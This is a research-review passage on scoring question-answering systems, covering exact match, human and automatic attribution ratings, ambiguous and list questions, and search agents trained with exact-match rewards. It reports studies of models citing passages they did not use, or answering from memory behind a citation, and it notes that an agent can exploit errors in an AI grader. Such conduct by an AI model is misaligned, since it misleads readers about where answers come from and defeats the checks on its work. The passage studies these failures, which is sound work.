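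Automation can reduce the work of keeping reference answers current. According to *RARE* (2025), PAT-Questions updates its answers by querying Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) replaces each stored answer with a script that opens a website at the time of the test and extracts the current answer. Such scripts can break when a website changes its layout. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits the maintainers of a benchmark with a similar weakness to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals, and to archiving each old version.

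Updates also make scores harder to compare over time. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) warns that frequent changes to a test can change the standard models are measured against. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, handles this with numbered releases. In October 2026, its maintainers corrected a reference answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They rescored the models' stored replies to that question without having to run the models again.

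In attributed question answering, new reference answers need a corpus that is at least as recent, or raters will accept old answers that exact match rejects. But *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) points out that rebuilding a search index can change a system's answers even if the model stays the same. Researchers who want to compare an old system with a new one have to run both on the same copy of the corpus. They cannot simply reuse the old human ratings, because the old system may now give a different answer or cite a different passage.

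### Choosing answers that don't change

The remedy that takes the least upkeep is to leave out questions whose answers can change, like the one about Clemson. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, did this for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Writers had to ask who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, rather than just who her partner is in the show. They could not add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make it contrived. A second person independently answered each question and judged whether its answer would stay the same. The researchers dropped the question if this person thought the answer could change or gave a different answer from the writer's.

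A reference answer can be wrong even when the fact hasn't changed. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Some of the errors came from reputable sources that contradict each other, such as two websites with different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or deleted dead and irrelevant source links, and finally checked for conflicting sources, discarding 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (about 12%). That percentage can't be applied to the original set, because earlier steps had favoured questions that several leading models got wrong, and models usually appear wrong when the reference answer is incorrect.

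SimpleQA Verified was still in use in August 2026, when *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, listed it among its tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, follows a similar rule but accepts questions with explicit dates, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" Both benchmarks can keep their reference answers for years with little work, but they can't measure whether a system notices that a fact has changed, or whether it cites a current source when an older one would support a different answer.

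## Questions with more than one valid answer

Another disagreement that Bohnet and colleagues examined concerns the question "where did the tea come from in the boston tea party". The reference answers are "England", "East India Company" and "the East India Company", so a system that answered "China" scored 0 on exact match. But the Wikipedia paragraph it cited supports that answer, explaining that the Tea Act of 1773 let the company sell tea from China in the American colonies.

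The question could be asking where the tea grew or where the shipment set out from, and "China" is right only for the first. Someone curious about the tea trade may mean the crop, while a student writing about colonial taxes may well mean the shipment. The references don't settle which is meant, since "East India Company" isn't a place and suggests that some annotators were thinking about who sent the tea. A system that answered "England" and cited the paragraph would have scored 1 on exact match, but it would probably have failed with raters because the paragraph mentions tea sent by the company but no voyage from England.

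### Telling the kinds apart

A question can have several valid answers without being ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. With a few more checks, their test separates five kinds of case:

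1. Choose one reading of the question. If the answers can't all be true under it, see whether different readings explain the conflict. If they do, the question is ambiguous. If they don't, the sources disagree.
2. If the answers can all be true, see whether one implies another, as being in Rome implies being in Italy. If so, they differ in level of detail.
3. If none implies another, see whether a full reply has to include them all. If it does, the question asks for a list. If any one of them would do, it is an open-ended request for an example.

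| Kind | Question | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did *The Simpsons* first air on television? | 19 April 1987 (as a short) or 17 December 1989 (as a prime-time show) |
| Sources disagree | When did Richard Nixon retire from the Naval Reserve? | Different dates on two reputable websites |
| Level of detail | Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree? | A peak, a state or a country |
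| List | Where was *Pirates of the Caribbean 2* filmed? | Several locations |
| Open-ended request | What kind of meat is used for shabu shabu? | Top sirloin, ribeye, wagyu and others |

Taken literally, the definition would also count the Nixon question as ambiguous if both dates are accepted as valid, even though the question is clearly worded and asking the user what they meant would not help.

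The Tea Party question is a borderline case. If "come from" has one meaning, China and England can't both be right, so the question is ambiguous. But Lee, Park and colleagues told annotators to group two answers if one response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. A response saying that the East India Company shipped Chinese tea from England would meet that condition.

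### How AmbigQA looked for every answer

Min and colleagues built AmbigQA to find out how many NQ-Open questions have more than one answer. Crowdworkers, who could search only English Wikipedia, looked for every plausible answer to a question. If they found several, they rewrote the question for each one, changing as few words as possible. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" seems clear until one reads the Wikipedia article. It became one question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square, on 4 November 2001, and another about the release in cinemas, on 16 November.

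Two workers separately annotated each development and test question. Unless their answers matched exactly, a third worker checked them and could combine the valid ones. Only one worker annotated each training question, and no one checked the answers.

| Set | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
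| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. The test figure is higher partly because NQ-Open's selection process admits a larger share of difficult questions to the test set. A question enters the test set if at least one of five annotators finds a short answer, but a development question has only one annotator. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding a short answer, the question has a 50% chance of entering the development set and a 97% chance of entering the test set (1 − 0.5⁵).

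In a sample of 100 questions with several answers, 39% could refer to more than one event, as in the Harry Potter example. Another 27% left a detail unspecified, such as whether a count of episodes includes a special, and 23% contained a name shared by two people or things. In 13%, the answer depended on when the question was asked. Some questions fell into more than one category.

These shares depend on what counts as a separate answer. Lee, Park and colleagues reviewed 1,679 AmbigQA questions, after removing those whose answers change over time. They reclassified 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 in the other direction. Their counts imply that 605 had originally been labelled ambiguous, so about a third of those had compatible answers. This makes little difference to exact match, because a correct answer missing from the references scores 0 whether or not it conflicts with them.

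Annotators who try to find every valid answer still miss some. Min and colleagues compared the answers of the two first-stage workers and found an F1 of only 60.8. For 29.4% of development questions, the final AmbigQA answers did not include the NQ-Open answer. The researchers checked 50 of these cases and found that the two datasets had recorded the answer differently in 44% and that the NQ-Open answer was wrong in 22%. For example, NQ-Open has John Fitch as the first person inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but Thomas Edison was inducted in 1973 and Fitch in 2006. In another 4%, the NQ-Open answer was reasonable and the workers had missed it.

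AmbigQA scores a set of answers instead of a single string. If a system gives *m* answers, of which *c* are correct, and the benchmark has *n* distinct answers, then

*P* = *c* / *m* and *R* = *c* / *n*

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as token F1. Each of a question's *n* answers can have several accepted wordings. For the question of who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*, NQ-Open stores only Cynthia Watros, but AmbigQA lists four actresses who played characters with that name or a similar one. One system answered "Brett Butler", one of the four. This answer scores 0 on exact match, but on AmbigQA it has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.40. A system that gives only one of the *n* correct answers gets an F1 of 2 / (*n* + 1).

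A stricter version of the score also checks whether the system has identified the reading of the question that goes with each answer. It compares the words the system added to or deleted from the question with those the annotators changed. If the annotators changed "Who made the play the crucible?" to "Who wrote ...", a system that only adds "in 2012" gets no credit, even though most of the words in its question match theirs.

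### What one recorded answer does to a score

Suppose a question has three equally good answers and the benchmark records one. A faultless system that chooses evenly among them will match the recorded answer a third of the time, so it scores 33.3% on such questions. More generally, let *aᵢ* be the chance that the annotator recorded answer *i* and *sᵢ* the chance that the system gives it:

Expected exact match = Σᵢ *aᵢsᵢ*

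Suppose a question has three valid answers, but exact match accepts only the one an annotator chose. A system that chooses evenly among the three scores 1/3 on average, whatever the annotators prefer. If annotators choose one of the answers 60% of the time, a second system that has learned always to give that answer scores 60%, although both systems always answer correctly.

More annotators reduce the problem if they work independently. The chance that at least one of five records answer *i* is 1 − (1 − *aᵢ*)⁵. If annotators choose the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the chances are 99%, 83% and 41%. The system that chooses evenly among the answers would then score 74%, and the one that always gives the annotators' favourite would score 99%. These figures are optimistic for NQ-Open, because its five annotators all looked at the same page, which may cover only one reading.

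This effect can reverse the ranking of two systems. In the invented example below, half the questions have one valid answer and half have three, but the benchmark records only one of the three. System A answers 80% of the questions correctly, and its correct answers to three-answer questions are split evenly among the three. System B answers 70% correctly, but its correct answers to three-answer questions match the recorded one 60% of the time.

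| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, one-answer questions | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Exact match, three-answer questions | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| Exact match, all questions | 53.3 | 56.0 |
| AmbigQA's F1, all questions | 60.0 | 52.5 |

System B scores 2.7 points higher on exact match despite answering fewer questions correctly. It needs to give the recorded answer only about 52% of the time to tie with the other system. If both systems cite a supporting passage for every correct answer and for no others, System B's AIS score is 70 and the other system's is 80, which reverses their order. A system can learn annotators' preferences from training questions or prompt examples, which may be one reason better-chosen examples raised PaLM's exact match far more than its AIS.

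Evidence that having several valid answers changes how exact match ranks systems is mixed. Min and colleagues rescored four systems on the NQ-Open test set using only the first reference answer for each question. Exact match fell by 8.8 to 11.7 points, but the ranking stayed the same. All four systems had trained on NQ-Open, so they may have learned similar preferences among valid answers. A reversal would be more likely between a trained system and one that has never seen the annotators' answers.

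They also found a real reversal in how two systems ranked, though its cause is less clear. Their own system, SpanSeqGen, beat DPR on exact match by 42.2 to 41.5. But on AmbigQA test questions with several answers, DPR had the higher F1, 23.2 to 20.7, when neither system had trained on AmbigQA. This test required several answers, and SpanSeqGen tended to produce too few, so the reversal may reflect that weakness more than any unfairness in exact match.

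### Asking for all the readings or items

In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) collected paragraph-long answers, rather than short strings, to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They wanted each paragraph to include every short answer and explain how the answers relate. For example, an answer about who ruled France in 1830 should name both rulers and explain that the ruler changed because of a revolution.

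ASQA has two ways to measure how many readings a paragraph covers. STR-EM is the share of the short answers that appear in it word for word. For Disambig-F1, a separate reading-comprehension model receives the paragraph and tries to answer each rewritten question from it. The score is the average token F1 between that model's answers and the references. To discourage long, rambling paragraphs, Stelmakh and colleagues combine this with the paragraph's ROUGE-L score against the human-written ones:

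DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

STR-EM and DR are both needed because they can rank systems differently. A system that simply returned one retrieved passage, averaging 197 words, scored 45.0 on STR-EM, while the best system that retrieved its own passages and wrote an answer from them scored 41.0. On DR, the first system scored 28.1 and the second 33.7.

DR had a correlation of 0.95 with human preferences across six sets of answers to 45 questions. People wrote two of the six sets, and these were much better than the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. DR and the human judges disagreed about which of the three systems that used retrieval was best, though with only 45 questions that could be due to chance.

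Another approach is to ask the user which reading they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarification question for each. Once the user replies, a short reference answer may again be enough. This approach suits a question about the capital of Georgia better than one about the location of the Colosseum, where asking for clarification would only waste the user's time.

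Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) built *QAMPARI*, a dataset of questions with at least five answers each, such as who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets. They generated the questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia tables, and crowdworkers checked the answers in the development and test sets against Wikipedia. These questions have a mean of 13 answers and a median of seven. Systems are scored on the precision, recall and F1 of the set of answers they return, and aliases are accepted. The best system reached an F1 of 32.8.

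QAMPARI's lists are also incomplete. One of the researchers spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for further answers, and found some for 70% of them. The average was 3.13 extra answers per question, and the maximum was 16. Adding these answers raised the systems' precision but did not change their ranking. In the NQ-Open test, too, missing answers lowered the scores without changing the ranking.

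*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) updated this kind of test. Its 9,045 questions ask for lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables, with explicit dates where an answer might otherwise change. Some also ask for details about each item, such as who received an award. A program splits the system's list into items and pairs each with at most one reference item, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall. An LLM judge then marks each pair correct or incorrect. Unpaired items in the system's list count as wrong, and missing reference items lower recall.

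One question is which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film, a South African award, between 2017 and 2022. The reference list has four films. A model named three of them and one nominee that had not won. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, but exact match on the whole list would be 0.

The automatic F1 scores agree closely with human grading. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared the two on 571 answers from three models, in which people had graded 3,313 items. Across individual answers, the Pearson correlation between automatic and human F1 was 0.965, and the Spearman correlation was 0.956. A judge model with 4 billion parameters scored answers almost identically to the 120-billion-parameter judge used in the main tests.

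GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 among models tested without extended reasoning, at 36.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 from memory but 84.7 when given the source page, so most of its errors came from missing knowledge rather than difficulty writing a list.

References can be incomplete even when automatic scores agree closely with human grading. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found errors in only 1.7% of the 481 questions they audited, but they checked each answer against a single Wikipedia table. If the table omits a qualifying item, an answer that includes it loses precision. *CulturalCrosswords* (November 2026), a crossword benchmark, has the same limitation. It gives credit for listed alternatives, but the paper acknowledges that unlisted answers may also be correct.

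### Supported answers that miss the point

Bohnet and colleagues doubt that anyone could list enough of the acceptable answer-passage pairs for a typical question, which is one reason they rely on human raters. Raters can accept an answer such as "China" even if nobody thought of it beforehand. But they don't judge whether the system chose the most likely reading of the question or gave a complete answer.

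The question "What does Billy Preston play?", from *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, could refer to a musician or a basketball player. A system that answers "basketball" and cites a page about the player should pass AIS, even if most people who ask mean the musician. If two reputable sources give different dates for Nixon's retirement, either date passes if the system cites the source that gives it. "Italy" passes as an answer to where the Colosseum is, although a visitor would probably want to know the city.

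Questions with list answers make the problem worse. If a basketball team has drafted 13 players and a system names one of them, citing a paragraph that confirms it, the answer gets full credit on AIS but an F1 of 2/14, or 0.14, under QAMPARI's scoring. If another system names all 13 but the evidence is spread over several paragraphs, the answer scores 1 on F1 and 0 on AIS, because attributed question answering allows only one paragraph as a citation and that paragraph has to support the whole answer.

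## Matching answers that the cited passage does not support

A system can also return the reference answer but cite a passage that doesn't support it. Exact match then gives full credit to an answer that the reader can't verify from the citation. We can learn little from Bohnet and colleagues' tables about how often this happens. At least 4.1% of their LLM-as-retriever system's answers must be of this kind, but where average AIS is higher than average exact match, the averages don't show whether there are any. Counting these answers requires both the exact-match and AIS results for each one.

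In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) collected exact-match scores and human judgements of attribution for questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. They tested CORA, a retrieve-then-read system that searches Wikipedia in many languages and answers in the language of the question. CORA reads an average of five to ten passages, depending on the language, and doesn't choose one to cite, so raters judged the passages one at a time.

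The resulting dataset, XOR-AttriQA, has about 10,000 rated examples, each with a question, an answer and a passage. Three raters judged each example, and the majority decided. In the main set-up, the raters spoke the language of the question and read machine translations of any passages in other languages. In a second set-up, English speakers rated everything in English.

Muller and colleagues expected nearly all matching answers to be supported, because CORA writes its answers from retrieved text. The table shows the share of exactly matching answers that raters found supported.

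| Language | By the top-ranked passage | By any passage CORA read |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 41.8% | 67.3% |
| Finnish | 67.9% | 80.4% |
| Japanese | 22.4% | 53.1% |
| Russian | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| Telugu | 72.4% | 93.1% |

The standard in the right-hand column is lenient, because an answer counts as supported if any of the passages supports it. A user who saw only the top-ranked passage would find support for fewer than half of the matching answers in three of the five languages. As with RTR-11 and RTR-12, choosing a better passage can increase support without changing any answers. When a model trained to recognise support chose the passage, the average share of all CORA's answers with a supporting citation rose from 25.8% to 36.8%. The best possible choice would have reached 41.3%.

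The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with about 26 of 49 answers being supported in Japanese and 54 of 58 in Telugu. The 95% intervals are roughly 39% to 66% for Japanese and 84% to 97% for Telugu. The gap between these two languages is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the languages between them is uncertain.

### Guesses, memory and incomplete passages

One Japanese question asks, in Muller and colleagues' translation, "Was Karl Marx a historian?" CORA answered "Yes", which matches the reference answer. The passage describes Marxism as a system of socialist thought that Marx and Friedrich Engels developed, but doesn't mention whether Marx was a historian. Muller and colleagues think that many such matches are lucky guesses. Random guesses on yes-or-no questions would match the reference answer half the time.

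A match is less likely to be luck when the answer is a name. A Bengali question asks for the mother tongue of the Marma people, and CORA's answer and the reference answer are both "Burmese". The cited passage describes the history and dialects of Burmese but never mentions the Marma. CORA may have picked the most prominent language in the passage or learned the connection in training. Muller and colleagues found that incomplete passages like this one were the most common problem among matching answers that seemed to draw on the retrieved text.

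Raters' own knowledge can also affect the count. One question, translated into English, asks how many countries there are in the United States, and CORA answered "50". The cited passage describes the US as a country composed of 50 states, a federal district and several territories. English-speaking raters accepted the passage as support, but Telugu-speaking raters, who saw the Telugu version, did not. Muller and colleagues suggest that the English speakers read the question loosely because they were familiar with the US. The Telugu speakers' verdict is closer to the AIS definition, since the passage doesn't support the claim that the US contains 50 countries.

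### Both errors in one table

Muller and colleagues report how often raters found support for matching answers, for non-matching answers and for all answers together. The share of answers that match a reference follows from these three figures. If *m* is the percentage of matching answers that are supported, *u* the percentage of non-matching answers that are supported, and *s* the percentage for all answers, the matching share is

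*p* = (*s* − *u*) / (*m* − *u*)

For Telugu, this is (31.7 − 19.2) / (93.1 − 19.2), or about 17%. For Finnish, it is (50.9 − 39.6) / (80.4 − 39.6), or about 28%. Multiplying out gives the table below, which does not appear in the paper. The figures are per 100 answers, and "supported" means supported by any passage that CORA read.

| | Telugu: supported | Telugu: not supported | Finnish: supported | Finnish: not supported |
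|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 15.7 | 1.2 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Does not match | 16.0 | 67.1 | 28.6 | 43.7 |

If *a* and *b* are the two cells in the top row for one language, and *c* and *d* the two below them, the question-level Pearson correlation is

*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

This comes to about 0.60 for Telugu and 0.37 for Finnish. Neither figure is directly comparable to Bohnet and colleagues' 0.45, which is a correlation across systems.

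About half of the supported answers in Telugu and slightly more than half in Finnish fail exact match. Some of these are correct answers in another form, such as "crore" for "ten million". Others differ from the reference in meaning, such as an answer naming the liver as the largest organ. Answers that match without support are much rarer, making up about 7% of the disagreements between the two scores in Telugu and 16% in Finnish.

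The smallest cells are also the least certain. The two groups of raters disagreed on 4.1% of Telugu examples and 10.5% of Finnish ones, so a different group could easily change the 1.2 for Telugu and the 5.4 for Finnish. The calculation doesn't work for Japanese, because the figures for the top-ranked passage imply that 25% of answers match a reference, while those for all passages imply 46%. The figures for Bengali and Russian are also less consistent than those for Telugu and Finnish.

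### Answers that no model could have memorised

Guessing and memory should matter much less when the questions are about records no model has seen. Choi, Hwang and colleagues built such a test from simulated retail data in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026). Language models played the buyers and sellers, and their interactions produced orders, reviews and customer inquiries like those in a company's private database. Ten models each answered 1,680 questions by searching these records.

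One LLM judge compared each answer with the reference. Another, without access to the reference, checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim in the answer. The table gives the results as shares of all 16,800 answers.

| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.0% | 0.9% | 42.9% |
| Incorrect | 24.7% | 32.4% | 57.1% |
| Total | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% |

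Only 148 of the correct answers (2.1%) lacked support. The answer to one question, about a seller's total revenue, is $11,296.83. That figure can't come from training data, because the seller and the sales exist only in the simulation, and a correct guess is very unlikely. Training data could still help a little with the product catalogue, which Choi and colleagues took from real Amazon listings.

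The comparison with CORA is loose. The judge considered everything the system had retrieved, whereas AIS raters see one passage. Answers also counted as correct if they agreed in meaning, even without an exact match. The systems were five years newer than CORA, and better models may use their evidence more consistently.

*MemoReason* (2026) tests the role of memory more directly by giving models the same tasks with real and with fictitious facts. On one set of questions whose answers could be extracted from the text, all nine models did worse with the fictitious version, six of them significantly. On questions that couldn't be answered from the document, models seemed slightly more likely to answer anyway when the facts were real, as they would if they were relying on memory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

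Even without one kind of error, correctness and support were not interchangeable in the retail test. The same formula gives a correlation of 0.57 between them, close to the Telugu figure, because 37% of the supported answers were incorrect. When Choi and colleagues supplied the right evidence for every step, one of their systems answered at least 97% of questions correctly, so most of the wrong answers probably came from faulty searches. For example, a system that looks up the wrong seller's orders can report an incorrect total that its evidence fully supports.

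### Citations added after the fact

A cited passage can support a matching answer even if the model didn't use it to produce that answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model is given retrieved passages when it writes its answer. Suppose a system is asked for the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin", citing a passage that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have relied on what it learned in training and then looked for a passage that agreed. The output is the same either way, so it gets full marks on both exact match and AIS.

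Post-hoc retrieval systems are designed to work this way. Wallat and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Command R+, a Cohere model that receives the passages before it answers. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to the end of a different passage. They then asked the question again to see whether the citation moved to the altered passage.

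The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages include only the cases in which the new answer repeated the old statement, about two-thirds of the total. Wallat and colleagues did not run a comparison without the added phrase, so some of the citations might have changed anyway.

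Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

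On Natural Questions, the citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%). The rate was 14.8% on HAGRID, which also pairs questions with Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text. Without the added words, none of these citations moved, because the model received the same input and its output was not random.

The control made a large difference in another version of the test, which altered a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the added words, the model cited this passage somewhere in its answer for all 69 Natural Questions claims, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. With the added words, it did so for 58, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation if there were no control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim itself, the rate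 was 13.0%.

Both studies show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't measure how often models ordinarily cite passages they didn't use to produce the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead be following an instruction to cite a passage containing the claim, since the added words do appear in the passage. An AIS rater would probably still reject the cartoon passage, because a stray "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't establish whom he plays or in which film.

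A more direct test changes the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, such as a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, they counted the claim as coming from memory. The share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen models to 15.7% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the four largest of the six models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

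These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The model may normally use the passage but fall back on memory when the date is obviously wrong. Some answers from the largest Qwen model included both the false value and the original, with a note that the source seemed mistaken. Abbas and colleagues counted these as using the passages.

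A supporting passage may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is true, wherever the answer came from. Where it came from matters more when facts change. A model that has memorized "2016" as the year of Clemson's last championship may keep giving that answer after its corpus has been updated, and cite a passage that contradicts it. Neither exact match nor AIS would have revealed this risk while the old passage still agreed with the old answer.

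Commercial search products can also retrieve the evidence and fail to cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that their responses mix claims from cited pages, uncited search results, and memory. Some claims are supported by a page that the response cites for a different statement.

### Exact match as a training reward

Developers also use exact match to train newer systems such as search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, read the results and search again if necessary. They often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many ways of answering and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes a common version in which the reward is the exact-match score for a single question, either 1 or 0. An agent that guesses the right answer earns the same reward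 as one that finds it in a source, so the reward does not directly encourage citing the right passage.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three existing agents, each trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct final answers. One of them, R-Search, also received rewards for steps in its search. The table gives the percentage of claims for which the added words moved the citation to a previously uncited passage.

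| Questions | Untrained base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

"Untrained" here means without the search training. Search-R1 and ReSearch don't differ significantly from the base model on any of the four sets. R-Search is worse on all four, but only the three-point difference on RAGTruth is statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so it can't exclude a smaller improvement.

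Every model received the same five passages and could not search for more. This keeps the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result may not hold for agents that choose their own evidence.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the written reasoning of search agents instead of their citations. An LLM judged whether the reasoning after each search used the results properly. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 scored 48.0 on exact match, and its reasoning passed this check 68.5% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the pass rate was 56.4%.

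Another version of Search-R1, with an extra reward for following the required output format, scored slightly higher on exact match for Natural Questions, at 48.8, but its reasoning passed only 24.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that it often issued another query without discussing what it had just retrieved. The low pass rate may partly reflect this missing commentary, since a model can use a passage without writing about it. Across the six agents they tested on Natural Questions, the correlation between exact match and use of the search results is about −0.1, though six agents are too few for a reliable estimate.

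Xu and colleagues then trained a version of Search-R1 with an additional reward for reasoning that used the retrieved evidence, weighted at 0.05 against 1 for exact match. Average exact match over seven question sets rose from 43.1 to 44.7, and the share of reasoning that passed the check rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. The second gain is less certain because the model that supplied the reward also graded the results. Its judgements had matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples, but an agent can learn to exploit the errors.

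When Xu and colleagues applied the new reward from the start of training, 76.6% of the reasoning passed, but average exact match was only 43.3. They got the better exact-match result by training on correct answers alone for the first pass through the data and then phasing in the reward.

Other developers reward the citations themselves. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a complex question into single facts and rewards an agent for supporting each one with a correct citation and linking them to the final answer. Adding this to the usual reward for a correct answer improved results on several search benchmarks. *STAMP* (2026) also rewards the individual search steps that found the cited evidence. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test during training, with a penalty whenever a few copied words lead the model to cite the wrong passage.

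## Automatic scoring of support

Evaluating one system on 1,000 questions, with five raters per answer, takes 5,000 ratings. At the 73 seconds per item that Rashkin and colleagues recorded for conversational answers, that is about 100 hours of work. Exact match takes almost no work but is a poor substitute for human ratings. Bohnet and colleagues therefore also tested AutoAIS, which uses a language model to check whether the passage supports the answer. Across systems, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings.

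### How AutoAIS works

AutoAIS treats support as a problem of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) establishes that another (the hypothesis) is true. It scores an answer in four steps:

1. Take the cited passage as the premise.
2. Combine the question and answer into one sentence, the hypothesis: The answer to the question "Q" is "A".
3. Give both texts to an inference model, which returns a probability that the premise establishes the hypothesis.
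4. Count the answer as supported if the probability is at least 0.5.

A system's AutoAIS score is the percentage of its answers that count as supported. The inference model is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six training datasets. They include sentence pairs that people labelled for inference, claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

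In the Simpsons example, the premise is the Wikipedia paragraph about Kavner's role as Marge, and the hypothesis is 'The answer to the question "who does marge's voice on the simpsons" is "Julie Kavner".' If the model returns a probability of 0.97, the answer counts as supported, and the reference answer "Julie Deborah Kavner" is not used. If the system had instead cited a paragraph about Kavner's part in the sitcom *Rhoda*, the passage would contain her name but not show who voices Marge. A good inference model should then return a low probability, perhaps 0.04, and the same answer would count as unsupported.

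AutoAIS omits the first step of the human procedure, in which AIS raters decide whether they can understand the response. Its threshold also discards the model's uncertainty, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

### Why averages are more reliable than single verdicts

AutoAIS tracked the raters' judgements much less closely on single answers, and how closely varied by system. Bohnet and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from individual scores.

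A little algebra shows how both results can hold. Let *S* be the share of a system's answers that raters find supported. Let *t* be the share of those that AutoAIS accepts, and *f* the share of unsupported answers that it wrongly accepts. The expected AutoAIS score is

*tS* + *f*(1 − *S*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*S*

If *t* and *f* are the same for every system and *t* is greater than *f*, this is a rising straight line. Apart from chance variation, the scores then rank systems correctly no matter how many individual verdicts are wrong.

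*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) estimates both rates. It tested the AutoAIS model on 230 answers from Bohnet and colleagues' study, half of which the raters had judged supported. The model accepted about 86% of the supported answers and 16% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, systems that raters scored at 50% and 65% would get AutoAIS scores of about 51% and 61%, so their order would be correct. Over 1,000 questions, random errors would shift each score by only about one point. Yet for the system at 50%, the correlation between automatic and human verdicts on single answers would be only 0.70.

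The published scores don't fit this line very well. Raters found 26.0% of RTR-2's answers supported, so its AutoAIS score should be about 34%, but it was 23.7%. The error rates must therefore differ between systems, and the retriever seems to matter. Across the seven rated systems that used BM25 to find the cited passage, AutoAIS was on average 5.0 points below the human rating. Across the ten that used GTR, leaving aside the two variants that used AutoAIS to choose passages, it was 0.8 points below.

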